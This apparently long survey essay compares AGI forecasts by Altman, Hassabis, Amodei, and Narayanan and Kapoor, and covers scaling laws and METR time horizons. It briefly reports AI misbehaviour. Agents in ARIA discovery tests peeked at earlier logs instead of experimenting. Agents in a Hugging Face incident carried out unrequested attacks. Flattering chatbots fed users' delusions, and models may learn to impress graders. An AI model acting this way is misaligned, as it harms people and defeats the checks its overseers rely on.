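Altman and OpenAI have attached dates to several steps along the way.

| Date | Milestone | How they stated it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI agents join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | "May" (January 2025) |
| 2026 | Systems that can work out novel insights | "Will likely" (June 2025) |
| September 2026 | An AI research intern | A company goal (2025) |
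| 2027 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world | "May" (June 2025) |
| March 2028 | An AI that can do research on its own | A company goal (October 2025), softened in June 2026 |
| January 2029 | AGI | "Probably" (January 2025) |
| About 2035 | Everyone can accomplish more than the most impactful person of 2025 | "Perhaps" (February 2025) |

OpenAI also expects AI to make discoveries of growing size.

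Only "probably" and "will likely" mean that something is more likely than not. "May" is much weaker, although readers often miss the difference. For example, a year after Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* called this "a bold prediction".

The research goals differ from forecasts because a company can set a target it doesn't expect to reach, and can later change it. In October 2025, OpenAI wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were describing people and machines working in "tandem", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. A system that did most of the research under human direction could meet the later goal but not the earlier one.

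### The "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond these milestones when the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. He ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported. He was more tentative in his other remarks, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun, according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

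OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as "a new generation of intelligence" and reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human level on that test.

Brockman's own definition of AGI fits his statement best. In a spring 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said he expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but able to do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. Astra was designed to work directly inside ordinary software, and Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman saw this ability as a possible start of the AGI era. In a demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and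 built a game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Whether Astra meets his definition depends on which failures are compatible with being able to do "almost any" task.

Altman's definition from *Three Observations* is easier to meet. Astra works at human level in many fields, but earlier models arguably did too, so that definition doesn't explain why the era should have begun in September 2026.

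OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar because it refers to most economically valuable work. Test scores and demonstrations can't show that a model meets it. Someone would have to give Astra a broad sample of paid work and check how often it succeeded without serious mistakes.

### Whether the bar is too low

If a company declares that AGI has arrived and ordinary life carries on, it may have set the bar too low. Altman's account makes this hard to rule out because he expects daily life to change slowly at first even after AGI arrives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if the transformation begins while life still seems normal, people can treat every new capability as another sign that it has arrived.

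Altman's own statements about the singularity support this criticism. In June 2025, he wrote that the world was past the event horizon. In July 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast released on December 6 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, these statements place the singularity first in the past, then in the present, then in the future. He seems to use the word to express a general sense that progress is very fast, and it can't be used to date any event.

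The best reply is that new abilities take time to spread, so a lack of visible effects is weak evidence of what a new model can do. Altman also asks readers to remember how strange it would have sounded in 2020 to predict something close to AGI by 2025, and how manageable those five years turned out to be. People may underestimate a large change once they have adapted to it.

This reply can explain a delay, but not an indefinite one. If models can do most computer work, companies should eventually produce much more with the same staff, or the same amount with fewer people. The longer they don't, the more likely the models lack something important.

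The definition of AGI also affects how surprising Altman's forecast is. A system with uneven abilities that still makes mistakes would naturally change daily life slowly, so the forecast is modest if AGI means that. It is much bolder if AGI means superintelligence, and no one has yet observed how people adapt to superintelligence.

Altman has also made the economic effects harder to judge. In the December podcast he called AI "massively deflationary", meaning that it would push prices down, and said GDP might fall while quality of life rose a great deal. This is possible, because if a service fell in price from $100 to $1 and people used ten times as much of it, they would spend $10 instead of $100 and still be better off. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but this is difficult when products change quickly. A test of Altman's forecast would therefore need to cover health, discoveries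 and what people can afford as well as total spending.

### Support for a slowdown

Altman has always treated gradual arrival as partly a matter of policy. OpenAI releases its models in stages so that people can learn to live with them. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* in April that society had to understand and absorb each new level of capability, "and that requires time". If models improve faster than society can absorb them, his forecast of gradual change may fail even if the technology arrives on schedule.

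The Hugging Face attack in July led OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He also said companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to the same article. On July 29 he told people in Washington that he supported legislation to slow development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

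By September Altman was willing to act before Congress did. Bloomberg reported that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies (summarised in Slashdot, 2026, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*). The next day he backed Amodei's essay and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on access for outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He expected the change to have drawbacks but thought it would be worthwhile.

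On November 30, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. In a commentary on the essay, under the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism will be fair unless someone sets the thresholds and can enforce them.

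Altman's reason, which he gave on the December podcast, was that he was not very confident companies could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found this conclusion hard to accept. He doubted the limit would have to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter too.

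## Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis: missing abilities first, then faster science

Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than Altman does, and until recently he gave later dates. He expects AI to transform science, but thinks today's models lack some of the abilities that scientists need most. In October 2026 he nevertheless expected AGI within two to three years, so he seems to think researchers will develop those abilities soon.

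### All the abilities of the human mind

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis defines AGI by the full range of human cognitive abilities because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method, telescopes and computers. He thinks nobody could be sure a machine was fully general if it could match only part of that range.

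No single person could meet this definition, because it covers the best work of history's artists, scientists and philosophers. An AI that couldn't invent a new theory would therefore fall short of Hassabis's AGI, even if it could do most office work and put many people out of a job. At Davos in January 2026 he also counted working robots as part of AGI, which makes the definition even harder to meet.

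### What the models lack

Hassabis has named several weaknesses in current models:

- They do not keep learning after training. He said they had a "goldfish brain", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. A model can look something up on the internet, but what it finds does not change the model itself.
- They have poor long-term memory, and they struggle to learn from just a few examples.
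- They need to get better at reasoning and planning.
- They are inconsistent. A model may solve a Mathematical Olympiad problem and then fail at elementary maths when someone words a question slightly differently.
- They can answer difficult questions but cannot come up with important new ones.

He made most of these criticisms between mid-2025 and early 2026, and models have improved a lot since. But in October he still thought AGI would differ from existing models in its consistency and original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

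Hassabis considers choosing the right question the hardest part of science. In a July 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), he said a good hypothesis ideally splits the possibilities in two, so that researchers learn something useful whether it is true or false. Twenty questions that each halved the possibilities would be enough to pick one theory out of about a million, while the same number with predictable answers would barely narrow the list. A good hypothesis must also be testable with the equipment scientists have.

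This is why high scores in mathematics aren't enough for him. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score shows that it can solve problems written by mathematicians, but not that it can come up with worthwhile problems itself.

### The Einstein test

A model would pass the Einstein test if it could repeat Einstein's work after being trained only on earlier knowledge. Hassabis has changed the details several times. With Fridman, he proposed a cutoff of 1900 and required both special relativity (1905) and general relativity (1915). With Manyika, he moved the cutoff to 1910 and required only general relativity. In February 2026 he moved it to 1911, according to Asia Economy's *DeepMind CEO*.

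The 1900 version is much harder because the model would have to work out both special relativity and Einstein's 1907 insight that a person in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. A model with a 1911 cutoff could start from both. The 1900 model would still have some clues. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes an 1887 experiment that failed to detect the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz tried to save the ether theory by proposing that objects shorten as they move through the ether.

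A model that passed would be strong evidence that machines can make a conceptual leap. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind uses general relativity as a case study for this reason. Zahavy argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing new explanations. Einstein had little observational data to go on, so finding patterns would not have been enough.

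But passing would leave most of Hassabis's definition untested. One discovery in physics would not show that a model can learn from experience, plan a long project or avoid elementary mistakes. The researchers would also have chosen the problem, and Hassabis considers choosing the problem the hardest part of science. Asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, for example, would give the model a large hint.

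They would also have to keep the answer from leaking in, perhaps through a modern footnote in a reprinted book. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, had a similar problem in its tests of scientific discovery. When old logs were visible, AI agents sometimes tried to look at earlier attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments.

Failure would be hard to interpret too. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to discover general relativity, and a model might fail because it was trained on too little text. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes an early attempt by Michael Hla, who trained a model on roughly 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. The model was tiny by current standards, so its results are weak evidence of what a much larger one could do.

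*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether AI can rediscover a range of known scientific breakthroughs. Using more discoveries would make the test less dependent on luck and on one field.

Hassabis has been inconsistent about what a system must do to count as AGI. In February he said of a system that derived general relativity, "that would be AGI". In 2025 he had wanted several achievements of this kind, such as inventing a game as elegant as Go. He had also suggested testing the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then having a few hundred of the world's top experts spend a month or two looking for obvious flaws. The 2025 standard fits his definition of AGI much better.

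### The disagreement with Amodei

At Davos, Amodei said he expected AI to speed up its own development by taking over coding and AI research. He thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within 6 to 12 months. Making chips and training models would still take time, but he found it hard to see how the process could take more than a few years.

Hassabis agreed that AI could automate much of coding and mathematics, where answers are relatively easy to check. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he expected natural science to take longer because checking a prediction about a chemical compound may require an experiment. If testing a program took a minute and testing a compound took a week, an AI running one test at a time could learn from 10,080 program tests in the time it took to get one result for a compound.

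Amodei could reply that AI research is largely coding, so AI could improve itself without doing any chemistry, and the much smarter system that resulted could turn to chemistry later. Hassabis thought this might work, but he called it "an unknown" whether AI could improve itself with no human involved. He said that in some fields, this might require AGI first. He also wondered how much of natural science could be solved by engineering and mathematics.

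AlphaFold provides some evidence for each of them. An average protein could fold into roughly 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, and AlphaFold can predict the right one within seconds. Google DeepMind used it to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science in about a year, which would have been impossible in a laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades.

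Protein folding also suited AI unusually well. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Someone looking for a new theory of physics may have very little data and no score to maximise.

Amodei attributed his disagreement with Hassabis to how quickly AI would take over coding, but Hassabis also doubted whether coding would be enough. If self-improvement fell short, Hassabis said, researchers would need other advances, such as continual learning and world models, which predict how the physical world behaves. Both said they would prefer the slower timeline.

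### From "five to ten years" to "two to three"

In May 2023, Hassabis predicted "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", Fortune (2023) reported. He described their capability more vaguely than in his later forecasts, which use the term "AGI".

By June 2025, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035 (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). A month later, he told Fridman there was a 50% chance by 2030.

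At Davos in January 2026, he said he was on "the same kind of timeline". He said progress in coding had been remarkable, but experiments were still slow and models couldn't pose good questions. Later in the session he described AGI as five to ten years away, or between 2031 and 2036. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who expects AGI no earlier than 2031 should give it less than even odds by the end of 2030.

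In April, Hassabis thought AGI was very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck, 澎湃新闻 reported. In May he began to see 2029 as a possibility. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes the change to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He pointed to AI agents, which had begun to work well enough that he could imagine how useful they would be in another year.

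He gave a similar explanation at Stanford, where Business Chief quoted his estimate as "2030 plus or minus a year". He said that several technologies he had expected later were coming together and that agents were becoming useful in people's work. He spoke in the week of Google's May developer conference, but some reports date his remarks to June because McDowell (2026) published the conversation on June 18. Some of those reports loosely paraphrase his estimate as "three to five years".

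Hassabis also said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios that some of his wording was "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. The dates he gives are therefore a better guide to how his forecast changed than his dramatic language.

In July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He gave no new reason for the timing. He wrote the piece to propose an American standards body that would test the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

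In October he told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". This puts it in late 2028 or 2029, about a year earlier than his central estimate in May. Press accounts say little about why he shortened his estimate. The Paper (澎湃新闻) points to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, but that would be weak evidence about AGI, because a system can be excellent at designing drugs and unable to do much else.

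Hassabis expects AGI soon even though it may still need a breakthrough or two, which nobody can schedule. One possible reason is that he is unsure whether it needs any. In 2025 he thought there was about a 50% chance that scaling up existing methods would be enough, and Google DeepMind put roughly half its resources into new ideas.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if existing methods are enough, and a 30% chance if they are not. If Hassabis thought both cases equally likely, the overall probability would be 55%. If he became 80% confident that existing methods are enough, the overall probability would rise to 70%. He could therefore bring his date forward without seeing any of the missing breakthroughs, but his forecast would then depend heavily on his judgement that existing methods are enough.

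### Abundance, and the stars

At Stanford, Hassabis multiplied his two comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, ten times the impact and ten times the speed, to get "a hundred X", which he said was probably an underestimate. He does not say how he measures impact, so the figure indicates how large a change he expects but cannot be checked.

He expects the benefits to begin with science, including new drugs, clean energy and advanced materials. Isomorphic Labs hopes to discover drugs in months instead of years. In 2025 he said AI systems that could significantly help with better batteries, solar panels and superconductors were probably less than five years away. He bet that fusion and solar power would be the main sources of energy in 20 to 40 years. He would first use AGI for physics, and hopes to work out the next level of the subject with AGI systems and leading human scientists.

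Much of the abundance he describes depends on cheap energy. Coastal countries could afford to turn seawater into drinking water. They could also split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, which would make space travel cheaper and might allow companies to mine asteroids. Hassabis thinks scarce resources might then no longer hold humanity back.

Even if electricity were free, somebody would still have to build and pay for the equipment each step needs, such as desalination plants, pipelines or rockets, and there would be no more land in central London. Hassabis accepts that abundance wouldn't solve every problem and that sharing it fairly would be difficult. He thinks it would require a new kind of economic system, and he has complained that economists are not taking the prospect seriously enough.

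His most widely mocked prediction came from a June 2025 interview with Wired. If AGI went well, he said, there should be an era of "maximum human flourishing" in which people "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." Wilkins took this to mean that people would start colonising the galaxy in 2030 and found it absurd.

Hassabis may have meant that the era would begin in 2030, with space travel coming later. This fits his statement at Stanford that he expected people to be travelling to the stars and using the resources of the solar system within 10 to 30 years. Even that is extremely ambitious. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and the Voyager 1 probe would take over 70,000 years to travel that far at its present speed. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 40 years,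 so people might set off within 30 years but would be very unlikely to arrive by then.

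## The case that society will change slowly even if AI is powerful

Amodei expects experiments and institutions to slow progress at first, and Hassabis expects natural science to move more slowly than coding. Both still think AI could fit about a century of change into a decade. Other researchers expect obstacles like these to last much longer, so that the largest effects take decades even if AI keeps improving quickly.

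The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They predict that AI's transformative economic and social effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades", and that people will keep control of AI as they do of other tools. They present this as the median outcome but don't give it a probability.

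*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) forecasts gradual effects on society even if AI capabilities advance rapidly. How well a new model performs should therefore not make anyone more or less sympathetic to this view, and GPT-6 Astra's test scores are weak evidence against it. Hospitals, law firms and factories reorganising around AI within a few years would be much stronger evidence.

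### Taking both AI and its obstacles seriously

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most recent version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

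They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They place many AI chief executives among those who see the potential and overlook the obstacles, citing Amodei's compressed century as an example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists several limits on what intelligence can achieve. He differs from them mainly because he expects a sufficiently capable AI to find ways around most of those limits within a few years.

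Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They think few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and they are founding a research organisation, STABL, to do so.

In medicine, Kapoor and colleagues share the sceptical view that clinical trials will still take years even if AI discovers drugs faster. But they also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Because the delay is partly a choice, their forecast of slow change is also an argument for reform.

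In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to AI that could improve itself. They now take the possibility seriously enough to want regular tests for it, but their view of the obstacles has hardly changed.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own source of delay:

1. Researchers invent a new method, such as large language models. Progress can stall on problems that need a fresh approach, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding one.
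2. Companies turn the method into a product, such as an AI code editor, an example Narayanan used in a World Bank presentation. A high test score does not show that a product is useful, so developers have to fit the model to what customers do.
3. People start using the product and learn what it is good for. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. AI companies have begun to help customers through this stage. OpenAI's engineers, for instance, have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides.
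4. Organisations change their procedures, jobs and rules. This often requires agreement between people with different interests. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the cost of failing to modernise it is now obvious.

The stages overlap, and *Lab vs. Life* points out that researchers also learn from how people use their products. But faster research does little to shorten the last stage. Suppose a new method takes a year to invent and a year to turn into a product, people take three years to learn to use it, and organisations take 15 to adapt. The whole process takes 20 years. If AI halved the time needed for invention and product development, the process would still take 19.

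AI may also speed up steps in a job that aren't causing the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier software has already made many routine steps quick, so the slowest step is often one that AI cannot shorten, such as a regulatory approval. In fields such as law, competition can cancel out the gains. If AI let both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, both would have more to read and neither would be better off.

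Some firms will adapt much sooner than others. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that because the leading models are widely available, differences in firms' results must come from how well each firm can absorb the technology.

### How electricity changed factories

Electric motors reached American factories in the 1880s but did little for productivity until the 1920s. Before electrification, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned shafts that hung from the ceiling, and the shafts drove rows of machines through leather belts (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

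Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, used a single motor to drive 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside was much the same.

Steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for factory machinery around 1900. Manufacturers then began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Later they gave every machine its own motor, which brought the largest gains. Machines no longer had to line up beneath a shaft, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the others.

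*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) dates the productivity gains from factory electrification to the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

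They attribute the slow start largely to factory owners having little reason to replace steam-powered plants that still worked. Electricity from power companies also became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917.

Electricity was only one cause of the boom. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Firms began hiring more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. Electrification is good evidence that a technology's benefits can depend on changes around it, but we can't use it to predict how many years AI will need.

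The IMF (2025) gives another reason for delay, based on the history of steam power. The industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much. If AI raised output by 20% in industries that made up 5% of an economy, total output would rise by only 1%.

### Tasks a computer can check

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if software can check whether the answer is right, for example by running tests on a program or checking a mathematical proof. Open-ended work, such as choosing a research question or running a school, has no comparable check.

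Training favours verifiable tasks because feedback on them is quick and easy to get. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A developer could have a model write 1,000 versions of a short program and grade them all within minutes. If it wrote 1,000 business plans, companies would never try most of them, and it might take years to find out whether the others worked. Developers can ask people or another AI to grade the plans, but people are slow and often disagree, and the model may learn to write plans that impress the grader but fail in practice.

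Tests tend to have the same bias because verifiable tasks are the easiest to score. Kapoor and colleagues are running a series of open-ended tests called CRUX to see how AI handles messier work. In the first results, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. These results cover only one kind of work. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks can also widen while AI improves at both, so open-ended tasks may take AI longer without being out of reach.

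The distinction affects the speed of social change because most jobs include both kinds of task. An AI might draft a contract in seconds, but no automatic check can show that the contract protects the client, so a lawyer still has to read it and take responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI.

### What 2031 might look like

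Narayanan and Kapoor avoid describing particular future years. In 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI rapidly becoming superintelligent, asked them what 2027 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025.

They think AI's social effects are harder to predict than the technology itself. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay about what AI would be like by 2026. They consider its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but its social predictions mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

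The argument for slow change implies a rough picture of 2031, in which AI would be far more capable than in 2026 and many people would spend much of the day giving it instructions and checking its work. Some occupations would have changed a great deal, but most working-age adults would still have jobs. Courts and hospitals would still hold people responsible for decisions, and new drugs would still go through trials, though perhaps faster ones. Economic growth might be higher, but far below the 10 to 20% a year that Amodei considers possible.

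Some of the most important changes would probably be unexpected. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few observers foresaw the popularity of AI companions or the way flattering chatbots can feed users' delusions. Many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, but this had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025.

They also expect the problems that came with earlier technologies, such as inequality, and they take accidents and misuse seriously. Capable models will probably be widely available, so Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They do not want to rely on making each model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They think some of the AI industry's strongest critics focus too much on slowing the technology.

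Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are specific enough to check. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did better at either, that would cast doubt on their belief that people can easily stay in control of AI, but it would be weaker evidence about how fast institutions change.

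### AI that helps with its own adoption

People who expect AGI soon reply that electricity is a poor comparison because an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, might help redesign the workplace where it is used. Sarma and colleagues find versions of this argument in the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Tom Davidson, who models the effects of AI. Highly capable systems might learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. Competition would give firms a strong reason to let the systems do this.

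Amodei's powerful AI, for example, can do anything a person can do remotely. A firm that hires a remote accountant provides a login, some documents and a manager, without rebuilding its offices. If an AI could start on the same terms, staff would have much less to learn and the firm could reorganise later. New firms could also design themselves around AI and take customers from older ones.

According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Astra came close in a demonstration, but how often it fails for ordinary users is a better test.

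AI has also spread faster than earlier technologies. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. It also reports that AI took two years to reach adoption levels that the internet reached in about five. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households. AI runs on equipment people already own, and they can use it by typing or speaking.

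Narayanan and Kapoor respond that it matters how long people use AI and what they use it for. In one survey, most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures still illustrate the distinction, but they may be out of date because models have improved so much since then.

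One example used to argue that society will change slowly counts partly against that argument. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models when people had to select them, but use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Poor product design, which OpenAI fixed with one release, was at least partly responsible for what looked like slow human learning.

### Delays that more intelligence may not remove

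The reply is most convincing for computer work inside a single organisation. The organisation has no building to replace, and the AI can teach people how to use it, so the four decades that factories needed are a poor guide to how long adoption will take.

The argument that AI could speed up its own adoption is less convincing when the delay comes from a lack of permission or agreement. An AI accountant might prepare excellent accounts on its first day, but it could not change who is legally responsible for mistakes. An AI could design a better air traffic control system, but governments would still have to pay for it and controllers would have to trust it. AI might help supporters of a change argue for it, but opponents could use AI too.

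Some delays also serve a purpose. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Drug trials are slow partly because they can reveal harms that nobody predicted, and a smarter drug designer would still need to test for those harms.

Old ways of working may even last longer in offices than they did in factories. According to an online summary of Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo & the Computer*, factories eventually wore out, which gave their owners a chance to rebuild. A company's data and procedures do not wear out, so nothing forces it to replace them.

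The case for slow change is weaker for AI's harms than for its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene. But a criminal can use AI to attack a network without waiting for any institution to reorganise, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. Harm could therefore arrive well before most of the benefits. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, adds that gradual effects at first would not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

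AI companies may also be an exception to slow adoption. They already work mainly in software and have strong reasons to use their own models, so AI could speed up AI research long before it changed the average hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside obstacles would still prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence. But they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

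## Whether measured trends lead to AGI within a few years

Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on society, but a company could still build AGI soon. People who expect this usually extrapolate from measurements of how fast AI has been improving. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI becomes more capable, fairly smoothly, as developers use more computing power and better methods.
2. Computing power and methods will keep improving at roughly the recent pace for several more years.
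3. The abilities that researchers measure are close enough to the ones AGI requires that the trend will reach human level within those years.

If all three premises are true, AGI should arrive soon. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two. A lot of evidence supports the first premise, and the second is plausible until about 2030. The argument depends most on the third, because a trend can continue for years without leading to AGI if researchers are measuring the wrong thing.

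### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that loss closely follows this formula:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate E and the other constants from many training runs.

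By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is E. Halving the remaining 0.25 would take about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as much data, or roughly 90 times as much compute, and would lower the loss to about 1.81. That reduction is equivalent to narrowing the choice of next token from about seven equally likely options to about six.

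Nobody can tell from the formula what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But to predict the date of AGI from a scaling law, a forecaster would need to know the loss at which AGI appears. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

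AI models can become much more capable with little change in their loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through post-training, which teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks after it has learned to predict text.

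Until February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then, it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes as a sevenfold acceleration. This is some evidence for short timelines, because pretraining, like post-training, is now improving quickly. But OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way the company measured it explains the shape of the curve.

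### How METR measures time horizon

Time horizons measure what models can do, so they are more useful than loss for forecasting AGI. METR introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called them the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

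P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If b is 0.86, for example, it is one-fifth as long.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. Two hours is the person's time, and agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares this person to a new employee or a contractor. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

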